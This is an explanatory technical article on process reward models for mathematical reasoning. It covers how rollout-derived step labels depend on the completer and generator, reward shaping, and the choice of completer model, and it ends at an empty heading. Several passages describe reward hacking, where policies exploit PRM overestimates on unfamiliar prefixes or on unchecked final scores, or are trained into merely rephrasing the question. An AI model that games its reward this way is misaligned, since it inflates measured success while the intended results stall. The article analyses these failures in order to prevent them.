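# How automatically labeled process rewards depend on the policy and go out of date

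## What a rollout-derived step label measures

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a worked solution written by a language model, which researchers call the policy. Most of the work concerns mathematics, because a program can compare a final answer with a known one. That comparison already gives a usable signal called the outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The outcome reward takes little compute, but it gives a twenty-line solution a single number, and it gives full credit to a right answer that the policy reached by bad reasoning. A PRM's step scores also show where the solution went well or badly.

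A step is often just a line of text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at each new line and describes them in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next step the policy takes.

PRMs have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, the policy generates N solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies the step scores to get a solution's score, so a single bad step is enough to make it low. In reinforcement learning (RL), the PRM rewards the steps in the policy's solutions, and each update changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded steps more likely. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025)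 describes a loop in which researchers generate data, train a PRM on it, use the PRM to improve a policy, and collect new data from the improved policy. Between two rounds of data collection, the PRM is scoring a policy that has changed since its training data was generated.

Training a PRM requires step labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions, which few groups can afford.

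### How rollouts become labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), first posted in December of that year, introduced the automatic method that much later work either adopts or argues with. It is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates a probability by sampling. It needs problems with known answers and runs like this:

1. A language model, the generator, writes solutions to the problems, and a script cuts them into steps.
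2. For each step, a completer (the same language model or another one) receives the prefix that ends with that step and continues it to a final answer. It does this N times. Each continuation is a rollout.
3. A program compares the N final answers with the known answer and counts the successes, K.
4. The count becomes the label of the last step in the prefix.

There are two common ways to do the last part:

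$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with about 500,000 problems, drew six to eight solutions for each from a mixture of Qwen models, and ran eight completions from every step. They discarded all steps after the first one labeled 0, reasoning that a step's validity no longer matters once an error has occurred.

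The completer takes the step as given and continues from it, and the label records how often the continuations reach the correct answer. The procedure does not check the step itself. The label also describes the whole prefix more than its last step, so a sound fifth step will get a low label if the second step contains a fatal error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines the quality of a step as the success probability of the prefix that ends with it.

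RL theory has a name for the quantity that the soft label estimates. The value of a prefix under some policy is the probability that this policy, starting from the prefix, reaches the right answer. Write $c_t$ for the prefix that ends with step $t$, and $\mu$ for the completer:

$$V^{\mu}(c_t) = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid c_t,\ \mu \text{ writes the rest})$$

The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

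$$A^{\mu}(c_{t-1}, s_t) = V^{\mu}(c_t) - V^{\mu}(c_{t-1})$$

(RL textbooks distinguish the value of a state from the value of an action taken in it, usually written Q. Here appending a step always leads to the same next prefix, so the Q of a step is just the value of the prefix that it produces.)

Value and advantage can rank steps in opposite orders. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a search that keeps only two partial solutions at a time. One prefix has value 0.60 and the other 0.30. From the better prefix, one step raises the value to 0.70 (an advantage of +0.10) and another lowers it to 0.55 (−0.05). From the worse prefix, a step raises the value to 0.50 (+0.20). A search that ranks by value keeps the 0.70 and the 0.55, and discards the step with the largest advantage. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies both ideas to agents, models that act over many turns, and calls them promise and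 progress.

Hard labels estimate something else again. Training usually pushes the PRM's score $r$ towards the label $y$ with the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(r, y) = -\,y \log r - (1-y)\log(1-r),$$

and for any given prefix the score that minimizes the average loss is the average label. With soft labels that average is the completer's value, call it $p$. With hard labels it is the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds, $1-(1-p)^N$, which depends on the number of rollouts as well as on the completer. Setlur and colleagues give the same expression for the success rate of a policy that samples N answers and can always recognize a right one. A hard label from eight rollouts therefore measures the prospects of a considerably stronger solver than the completer that produced it.

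Labels for the same step can differ widely between completers. In an invented example, a generator has written three steps of a solution, and three completers each finish that prefix eight times. The completers' true success rates from the prefix are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95.

| Completer | Expected soft label | Standard deviation of the soft label | Chance of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
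| Weak | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.996 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.08 | nearly 1 |

The prefix is identical in all three rows, but the soft label varies with the completer's ability across almost the whole scale. The hard label barely separates the middling completer from the strong one. With the weak completer, it is close to a coin toss, because all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time and the step then enters the training set as a mistake. More rollouts reduce the noise in a label but don't remove its dependence on the completer. With 64 rollouts, the weak completer's soft label settles near 0.10, still far from the strong completer's 0.95, and its hard label is positive about 99.9% of the time.

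The rows could also describe a single policy early, midway and late in its training. A soft label of 0.10 from the early policy would then be badly wrong for the late one, even though neither the prefix nor the label had changed.

### Whose future, and whose prefixes

Two models stand behind every rollout-derived label, and talk of "policy dependence" often runs them together. The completer fixes what number a prefix gets, because the label counts the completer's successes. The generator fixes which prefixes get a number at all. Both appear in the training objective:

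$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d_G}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim L_{\mu}(c)}\left[\,\ell(r_{\theta}(c),\, y)\,\right]$$

Here $d_G$ is the distribution of prefixes that the generator $G$ writes, $L_{\mu}(c)$ is the distribution of labels that the completer $\mu$ yields for prefix $c$, and $r_\theta$ is the PRM with weights $\theta$. Changing the completer changes the target on every prefix where the old and new completers' success rates differ, even if the PRM had fitted the old target perfectly. Changing the generator keeps the targets the same but changes which prefixes the PRM is trained on, and its scores on all other prefixes depend on generalization. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the generator would stop mattering on any prefix that it sometimes writes, but the scores would still depend on the completer.

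These roles are easy to confuse because one model often fills several of them. Suppose the policy served as both generator and completer, and RL then changes it. The success rates that the PRM was trained to predict change too. If the policy has learned to catch its own sign errors, it now recovers from prefixes that used to lead it to wrong answers, and a PRM that still predicts the old success rates scores those prefixes too low. Separately, the policy begins to write prefixes unlike those in the PRM's training set, perhaps longer or built on a method it rarely tried before. The PRM can score these unfamiliar prefixes too high or too low, and RL reinforces whichever steps score too high. This is one route to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended result stalls or falls.

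The two problems also need different fixes. Fresh rollouts from the new policy on the old prefixes would update the target, but the data still wouldn't cover the prefixes the new policy produces. Labeling the new policy's solutions with the old completer would cover those prefixes, but the labels would still be based on the old completer's success rate.

If the completer was a third model that isn't being trained, its success rates don't change when the policy does, so the labels still describe that model accurately. But the assumption that its success rates are a good guide to the policy's may no longer hold.

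Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error in a way that keeps most of this apart. Let $\pi_1$ be the model whose rollouts made the labels and $\pi_2$ the policy that the PRM now scores:

$$r_\theta(c) - V^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r_\theta(c) - V^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{misfit to the old success rate}} + \underbrace{V^{\pi_1}(c) - V^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{change in the success rate}}$$

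The right-hand bracket is completer dependence, which better training on the old labels cannot reduce. The left-hand bracket is ordinary prediction error. Unfamiliar prefixes increase it, but so do unfamiliar problems and scarce training data, so it does not isolate the generator's effect.

Qiao and colleagues' own check of the split has the same limitation. They trained a PRM on problems that combine images and text, then measured how often a small model, InternVL2.5-2B, succeeded from given prefixes, with 16 continuations for each. On held-out prefixes from UniGeo, a geometry dataset also used in training, the PRM's scores were higher than the small model's success rates. These prefixes resemble the training prefixes and the main change is the completer, so the overestimate is decent evidence of completer dependence. On MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data, the overestimate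 was larger. But the MathVision problems were new, and the small model had written the prefixes as well as completing them, so the extra error could come from any of these changes.

### Correctness or progress

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that a step's label should not depend on the completer. They consider the correctness of a step an intrinsic property of the reasoning that "should be invariant to policy choice", so they treat any variation with the completer as label error. They sort the errors into two kinds. A false positive is a wrong step that gets a high label because the completer later corrects it, and a false negative is a right step that gets a low label because the completer later makes a mistake.

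They show both in the scores of a PRM they trained on rollout labels. In one solution, the policy correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and the PRM gives the step 40.3 out of 100. In another, the policy treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the step gets 88.9. Xie and colleagues also measured the gap between rollout labels and human labels more systematically, and found it with both weak and strong completers.

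Earlier work had made much the same distinction. Zhang and colleagues separate PRMs, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. They argue that training on rollout labels brings value-model principles into the PRM. *SCAN* (2025) states that a PRM trained this way estimates only the completer's potential to reach the right answer from the current step.

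Setlur and colleagues want process rewards that help a policy find right answers. They doubt that such rewards should measure correctness, because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. They argue that a process reward should measure progress, which they define as the advantage of a step under a prover policy, a completer chosen to differ from the policy in training. A reward defined this way always depends on a policy, so the question is which prover to choose. Their experiments suggest that neither the weakest nor the strongest is best. Their argument doesn't support the usual rollout labels either, because those record value rather than advantage, and the completer is often just the model at hand.

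The two views agree on most steps. They differ on steps that are correct but make no progress, such as a restatement of the question, and on wrong steps that the completer reliably repairs. The 481 step may be the second kind. If the completer would go on to test 481 for factors nine times in ten, then 88.9 is a good estimate of the step's value, even though it is a bad judgment of the step's correctness.

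If the prefix in the table of three completers contains an error, its label should be 0 under the correctness view, but all three completers give a positive hard label more than half the time. If the prefix is correct, the label should be 1, and the weak completer's hard label is wrong 43% of the time. Under the progress view, none of these labels is wrong as a description of its own completer, though scoring the third step would also require rollouts from the prefix that ends with the second step.

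Both definitions remain in use. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) makes the dependence on the policy explicit by defining success probability only "under a language model". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines PRMs in terms of correctness, and notes in a footnote that some work defines them as value functions.

In a nearly direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, with rollouts and with a large language model that judged each step, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, the PRM trained on judge labels reached an average F1 score of 46.5, compared with 40.1 for the PRM trained on rollout labels. In best-of-8 selection, the rollout-label PRM did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% compared with 65.3%. We would expect this pattern if judge labels track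 correctness and rollout labels track value, but only the ProcessBench gap is large enough to rely on, and a majority vote over the eight answers beat both PRMs in best-of-8 selection, at 66.2%. Xie and colleagues report that cleaning rollout labels to better match correctness improved both error-finding and best-of-8 selection, so the two aims may conflict less in practice than in theory.

Human labels are the natural comparison because a person judges the step directly, without a completer. *AutoPRM* (2024) repeats a criterion from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, under which a step counts as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if it makes the right solution unreachable without revising that step. The second condition depends on what remains possible for any solver, rather than on a particular model's success rate. Lightman and colleagues asked people to label a step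 positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Labels of this kind do not go out of date when the policy improves, because whether a step is sound does not depend on the policy.

Human-labeled data still depends on the generator, however. Every solution that Lightman and colleagues had people label came from one fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4. Instead of sampling its solutions at random, they favored "convincing" wrong answers, which their best PRM at the time rated highly, so the choice of prefixes also depended on earlier versions of the PRM. They then tested the finished PRM by best-of-N selection over samples from the same generator. It scored 78.2% on held-out problems from the MATH dataset, but the prefixes it judged were similar to those in its training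 data. Solutions from a policy that writes differently would be a harder test for a PRM trained on the same human labels.

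## When labels from another policy still reward the right behaviour

Rollout labels often score a policy with the success rates of a different model or of an earlier version of itself. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey on reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, warns that one policy's value estimates may not be a valid reward for another policy. The warning is right about values, but in theory the exact advantages of any policy, however weak or out of date, sum over a whole solution to a total that ranks right answers above wrong ones.

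### Why the advantages add up

Take a solution of $T$ steps, where $c_0$ is the bare problem and $c_T$ the finished solution. The completer $\mu$ serves as the reference policy. The sum of the step advantages is

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(c_{t-1}, s_t) &= \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{\mu}(c_t) - V^{\mu}(c_{t-1})\right] \\ &= V^{\mu}(c_T) - V^{\mu}(c_0) \\ &= R - V^{\mu}(c_0)\end{aligned}$$

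Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel (a telescoping sum). Once the solution is finished, $\mu$ has nothing left to generate, so $V^{\mu}(c_T)$ is the outcome reward $R$. The other remaining term, $V^{\mu}(c_0)$, is the reference policy's success rate on the problem, and no step in the solution can change it.

If $\mu$ solves the problem 20% of the time, every correct solution totals +0.8 and every wrong one −0.2. If $\mu$ solves it 90% of the time, the totals are +0.1 and −0.9, so the gap is still 1.

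Raw values don't cancel in the same way. In an invented example, the reference policy solves a problem half the time, so the starting value is 0.5. Solution A reaches the right answer in one step, while solution B takes four steps and ends with a wrong answer.

| Step | Value after the step | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 (right answer) | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| **A, total** | **1.0** | **+0.5** |
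| B, step 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| B, step 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, step 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, step 4 (wrong answer) | 0 | −0.6 |
| **B, total** | **1.8** | **−0.5** |

A reward that sums the values gives B nearly twice as much as A. B made one small gain at its first step, and the sum counts the resulting value three times. Ten more steps that left the value at 0.6 would add another 6 points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer trajectories or delay the end of the task. Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as rewards in RL runs and got policies that only rephrased the question.

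### The link to reward shaping

RL researchers met this problem long before language models. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses this case to introduce the remedy. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

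$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as early ones. The bicycle now loses on the way back whatever reward it gained on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a term of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ is. They also showed that other additions to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless we assume more about the problem.

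Rewarding a policy with $\mu$'s advantages is the same as rewarding it for the final answer and adding potential-based shaping. Let the potential of an unfinished prefix be $V^{\mu}$, let the potential of a finished solution be 0, and set $\gamma = 1$. The reward for each step before the last is then $V^{\mu}(c_t) - V^{\mu}(c_{t-1})$, which is its advantage. The reward for the last step is the outcome reward plus the shaping term, $R + 0 - V^{\mu}(c_{T-1})$, which is also its advantage.

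Because $\Phi$ is arbitrary, its accuracy doesn't affect which policy is best. Soft labels from an early checkpoint, hard labels or random numbers would all leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the program takes differences and checks the final answer. The theorem also applies to suboptimal policies, which matters because a policy in training is never optimal. Klassen notes that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount in a given state, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by return.

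The potential can even change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this. It requires only that each difference use the old state's potential at the time of departure and the new state's potential at the time of arrival. Each state's potential then appears twice in the sum with the same value and cancels. A PRM can easily meet this condition if one version scores the whole solution and any update waits until the next batch. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the same flexibility to keep improving its potential throughout training.

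### Jia and colleagues' theorems

The shaping results assume that someone can compute the potential and check the outcome. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examined what happens when a learned model only approximates the advantages. They assumed a fixed number of steps $H$, a total reward between 0 and 1, and known transitions. Transitions are always known when solutions are built by appending steps.

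The analysis assumes that a learned reward is close to the advantages of a reference policy $\mu$, on average over some distribution of states and actions, and that RL finds a policy close to the best one under that reward. This policy's true performance then falls short of the best possible by at most the optimization error plus $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error of the learned reward. Here $C$, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often any policy could visit a state and action and how often the data does. The bound doesn't require $\mu$ to be good, recent or related to the policy in training.

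With exact advantages, the error term is zero and $C$ drops out, but with learned advantages the bound is loose. For ten steps, $C = 4$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, it still permits a loss of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For language models, $C$ would be far larger than 4. Jia and colleagues observe, in their analysis of a different training method, that when each state contains all the text so far, covering single steps is essentially the same as covering whole trajectories. If a policy had just four possible next steps at each of ten points, there would be about a million complete solutions, and $C$ would have to grow roughly with that number. The theorem therefore strongly supports using exact advantages from any policy, but it provides little information about a PRM's errors on solutions unlike its training data.

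Their second result is a small counterexample showing how values can fail. The first step leads to position $b$ or position $c$. From $b$, the better second step earns 1 and the worse one 0. From $c$, the better step earns 2/3 and the worse one 1/2. The reference policy goes to $b$ and would take the worse second step from either position, so its value is 0 at the start, 0 at $b$ and 1/2 at $c$.

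| Route, with the better second step | True reward | Sum of $\mu$'s values | Sum of $\mu$'s advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the summed values goes through $c$ and loses 1/3 of the achievable reward, while one trained on the summed advantages goes through $b$. Both sums use the same exact success rates, so more rollouts or a better network would not fix the values. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of training a language model on approximate values is "theoretically incorrect". That is fair as a claim about guarantees, but it doesn't mean that values fail on every task, since the counterexample needs a reference policy that performs badly from the better position.

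### What the policy's own advantages add

If advantages from any policy are safe, the freshest possible ones, from the current policy itself, might seem the best choice. In expectation they add nothing new. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower the log-probability of each step in proportion to some credit for that step. With the outcome reward alone, the expected gradient for policy $\pi$ is

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(s_t \mid c_{t-1})\; A^{\pi}(c_{t-1}, s_t)\right]$$

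where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's success rate. Setlur and colleagues add $\alpha$ times a prover's advantage to the credit for each step. If the prover is the policy itself, the total credit is $A^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi}$, and the expected gradient becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,\nabla J(\pi)$$

They describe the result as exactly the same update as training on outcomes only. More precisely, the gradient has the same direction and is $1+\alpha$ times as long, much as if someone had raised the learning rate. (If training also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, the larger reward makes that penalty relatively weaker.)

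Exact advantages can still make the gradient less noisy. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. Outcome-only training credits the step with $R - 0.5$, which is +0.5 in 60% of solutions and −0.5 in the other 40%. The average is correct, at +0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.49, so it takes about 24 samples for the standard error to fall to the size of the signal. An exact advantage is +0.1 every time. Adding it to the outcome credit with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the signal without changing the noise.

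How much per-step rewards can help in principle depends on whether the policy learns from a fixed dataset or has to explore. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues shows that when a fixed dataset has good coverage, learning from total rewards is no harder statistically than learning from true per-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that have to explore, and identifies a fundamental separation between the two kinds of feedback. A policy in RL has to explore, so the offline theorem alone can't show that step rewards are unnecessary.

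Process rewards add no new direction to the expected gradient if they are the exact advantages of any policy $\mu$, not just of $\pi$ itself. RL normally credits a step with all the reward from that step onwards, and the advantages from step $t$ to the end sum to $R - V^{\mu}(c_{t-1})$. The subtracted value doesn't depend on the step the policy takes at $t$, so it doesn't affect the expected gradient. The process rewards therefore contribute $\alpha\,\nabla J(\pi)$ for any $\mu$.

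In one common setup, the summed advantages have no effect on the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several solutions to the same problem and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding $\alpha$ times the summed advantages changes a solution's reward from $R$ to $(1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(c_0)$. Subtracting the average removes the constant term $\alpha V^{\mu}(c_0)$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+\alpha$, so every sample gets the same update as it would without the added advantages.

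A prover can therefore change the direction of the policy's training only if steps are not credited with the full sum of the prover's advantages. Setlur and colleagues avoid the full sum by crediting each step with only the prover's advantage at that step.

### Where the guarantee stops

Crediting only the immediate step can mislead a policy even when the advantages are exact. At the first choice in Jia and colleagues' example, $\mu$'s advantage is 0 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$, so the process reward favors $c$. The full sum of advantages favors $b$ because the next step there earns +1, but the first step gets no credit for that. Suppose $\mu$ is an early version of the policy, from before it learned to finish the work from $b$, and the current policy always takes the better second step. The effective reward that Setlur and colleagues use, the policy's own value plus $\alpha$ times the prover's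 advantage, is then 1 for going to $b$ and $2/3 + \alpha/2$ for going to $c$. When $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3, $c$ has the higher effective reward, so the advantages based on $\mu$'s old success rates steer the current policy to the worse position.

Setlur and colleagues recognize that the process term alone resembles imitation of the prover, so they keep the outcome term to let the policy go further than the prover would. Whether the process term helps depends on the choice of prover. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) analyzes how errors scale when a learner consults an oracle for the expected future cost of each state. Optimizing one step at a time is correct if the oracle is perfect for the optimal policy, but if the oracle is off by $\epsilon$, the one-step learner can lose on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 times the oracle's error at a discount factor of 0.95. Looking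 more than one step ahead reduces the loss.

Learned scores raise a separate difficulty, and its seriousness depends on how the program turns them into rewards. If the PRM scores prefixes and the program takes differences, the errors in the middle cancel just as exact values do, and what remains is

$$r_\theta(c_T) - r_\theta(c_0)$$

If we replace $r_\theta(c_T)$ with $R$, the result of checking the final answer, the PRM's mistakes can't change the ranking of solutions. Without the check, the whole reward depends on the PRM's score for the finished solution, which makes reward hacking possible.

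The shaping literature handles this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that ending episodes in states with arbitrary potentials can change the optimal policy, but allows it anyway, accepting a weaker guarantee in return for faster learning. Work on language models sometimes leaves a final score in place too. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the potential is a learned score for the reasoning so far, set to zero for the bare question, so the shaping rewards for a complete response sum to its learned score. Because the policy can influence that score, invariance has to come from how the training reward combines the score with the correctness check, not from the usual cancellation alone.

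Adding the PRM's score to the reward with a small weight can still make training favor a less accurate policy. Suppose the reward is $R$ plus half the PRM's final score, which lies between 0 and 1. Every right solution then earns a higher reward than every wrong one. But a policy that is right 60% of the time with an average final score of 0.5 earns 0.85 on average, while one that is right 50% of the time with an average final score of 0.9 earns 0.95.

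If a PRM predicts advantages directly, instead of scoring prefixes for later subtraction, its errors can add up across steps instead of cancelling. If it overrates empty steps by 0.05 each, twenty of them add a full point, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. This is why Jia and colleagues' bound includes the number of steps.

A discount can also leave terms that don't cancel, and this may be intentional. If a program adds up the terms $\gamma\Phi(c_t) - \Phi(c_{t-1})$ without discounting the sum itself, each intermediate prefix leaves a penalty of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(c_t)$, which longer solutions incur more often. *SHAPE* (2026), which applies potential-based shaping to language-model reasoning, uses a length-dependent discount factor to discourage verbose reasoning. Such a design gives up some of the invariance in return for shorter solutions.

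Taking the minimum of the values along a solution avoids rewarding padding, because extra steps can never raise a minimum. With exact values, it also gives every wrong solution 0, since the last value is 0. But the minimum for a right solution depends on the reference policy. Suppose the current policy is right 90% of the time with one method, but the old policy used as the reference had only a 10% chance of success from the hardest prefix along the way. The method then earns an average reward of at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An easier method that is right half the time, and whose right solutions never drop below an old success rate of 0.6, earns at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The old labels therefore push the policy towards the easier method, even though it is now right more often with the harder one.

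### Which kinds of staleness do harm

The theory treats a change in the policy's success rates differently from a change in the prefixes it writes.

| How training uses the scores | Exact success rates from an older or different policy | PRM errors on unfamiliar prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of prefix scores, full sum, checked final answer | Harmless | Harmless |
| Differences of prefix scores, full sum, unchecked final score | Harmless | Harmful if the PRM misjudges finished solutions |
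| Directly predicted advantages, full sum | Harmless | Harmful, and errors accumulate |
| Advantages credited to their own step only | Can be harmful | Can be harmful |
| Minimum of the values | Can be harmful | Can be harmful |
| Sum of the values | Can be harmful, even with fresh labels | Can be harmful |

In the second row, old success rates do no damage because the value of a finished solution is $R$ for every policy.

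"Harmless" here means that the order of policies stays the same. Bahrpeyma separates this from the question of whether shaping makes a task easier to learn, where theory is much less helpful. The clearest result is Wiewiora's proof, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial value estimates. A bad potential therefore acts as a bad initial estimate, which the learner has to correct with experience. The proof covers learners that store value estimates, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

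Old labels make policy gradients noisier. Suppose the current policy succeeds from some prefix 90% of the time, but the labels come from an older version that succeeded 10% of the time, and the process rewards are the only rewards. Under full-sum credit, the next step gets $R - 0.1$, which is usually +0.9, whereas current labels would usually give +0.1. The expected gradient is the same, but the mean squared credit is 0.73 instead of 0.09, so each sample is roughly eight times as noisy.

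## Choosing the model that completes the rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* labeled steps using rollouts from a small model, LLemma-7B, which completed solutions that other 7B and 13B models had started. The resulting PRMs then ranked solutions from policies with up to 70B parameters. A stronger completer would use more compute, which might be worthwhile if its labels were more accurate. The completer could also be the policy itself or a model chosen because it differs from the policy.

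### Strong and weak completers make opposite errors

Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen2.5 models, four specialized in mathematics and three general-purpose, to complete prefixes from a test subset of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human-labeled steps. They then measured how well the resulting hard labels match the human labels.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy after removing self-corrected rollouts |
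|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.669 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.706 |
| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.684 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.703 |
| 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.710 |
| 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.684 |
| 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.672 |

No completer's uncorrected labels match the human labels on more than two-thirds of steps. Model size makes little difference. The two instruction-tuned math models tie at 0.665 accuracy, and among the general models, going from 7B to 32B parameters adds only two points. Math training matters more, since even the 1.5B math models beat the 32B general model on both measures.

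A more capable completer doesn't help much because, although it tends to fail less often after a sound step, it more often reaches the right answer after a flawed one. In an example from *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133, and the prefix wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from there and ends with a fraction. A strong completer finds that these factors don't lead to whole numbers, switches to the factor pairs 133 × 1 and 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer, 205, so the flawed step gets a positive hard label.

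The last column of the table shows how much the first kind of error contributes. Xie and colleagues had a language model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) read the rollouts, and counted a successful rollout as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. This relabeling can only turn positive labels into negative ones, so any rise in accuracy is a lower bound on the share of steps that had wrongly received a positive label. That share is at least 10% for the general 7B model and at least 1.4% for the smallest math model. After relabeling, the general models are about as accurate as the math models, so self-correction seems to explain most of the gap between them. But self-correction doesn't simply increase with model size, because the 32B model gains no more from relabeling than Math-1.5B-Instruct does.

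In a smaller test, the stronger completer did better. Wang and colleagues compared Mistral-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on only 50 problems from PRM800K, using eight rollouts per step. Mistral's hard labels were right 78.2% of the time and Qwen's 83.4%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, who compared models much closer in ability.

Wang and colleagues raised label accuracy to 94.1% by keeping only the steps that both completers labeled the same way. If all three percentages cover the same set of steps, the completers agreed on about 70% of them and were both wrong on only about 4% of all steps. The method works because a strong completer's failure is good evidence that a step is wrong, and a weak completer's success is good evidence that a step is right, since weak completers seldom repair mistakes. However, it discards the other 30% of steps,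 which probably include many of the subtle errors that are most important for training a PRM.

Whether a completer is weak or strong also depends on the problem. *SCAN* tested four completers on the 3,400 human-labeled solutions in ProcessBench, and used 16 attempts per problem to estimate how often each completer solved it unaided. When a completer rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first error too early. For a capable Qwen math model, the labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while for a Llama model they were spread more evenly. *SCAN* concludes that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty. A strong model may recover from almost any mistake on a very easy problem, and a weak one may fail from every prefix on an Olympiad problem.

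*SCAN* also adjusts some soft labels for the completer's ability. It divides each of these labels by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. Suppose one completer solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds from a certain prefix 38% of the time, while another has rates of 95% and 90%. The adjusted label is about 0.95 for both.

This adjustment can't add information that the rollouts lack. In an invented example, a solution takes a flawed step, and three completers have these success rates just before and after it.

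| Completer | Before | After | Change | Chance of a positive hard label after the step | Rollouts per prefix to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 | nearly 1 | about 490 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Weak | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.08 | about 300 |

(The hard labels use eight rollouts. The last column gives the number at which the standard error of the change falls to the size of the change.)

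The strong completer's hard label for the flawed step is almost always positive. The weak completer's label is usually negative, but its label for the correct prefix before the mistake is also negative 85% of the time. The middling completer's hard label usually misses the error too, but the drop in its success rate reveals it. If the flawed step came first in the solution, *SCAN*'s adjustment would still give it 0.99 with the strong completer.

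### Rewarding progress under a prover

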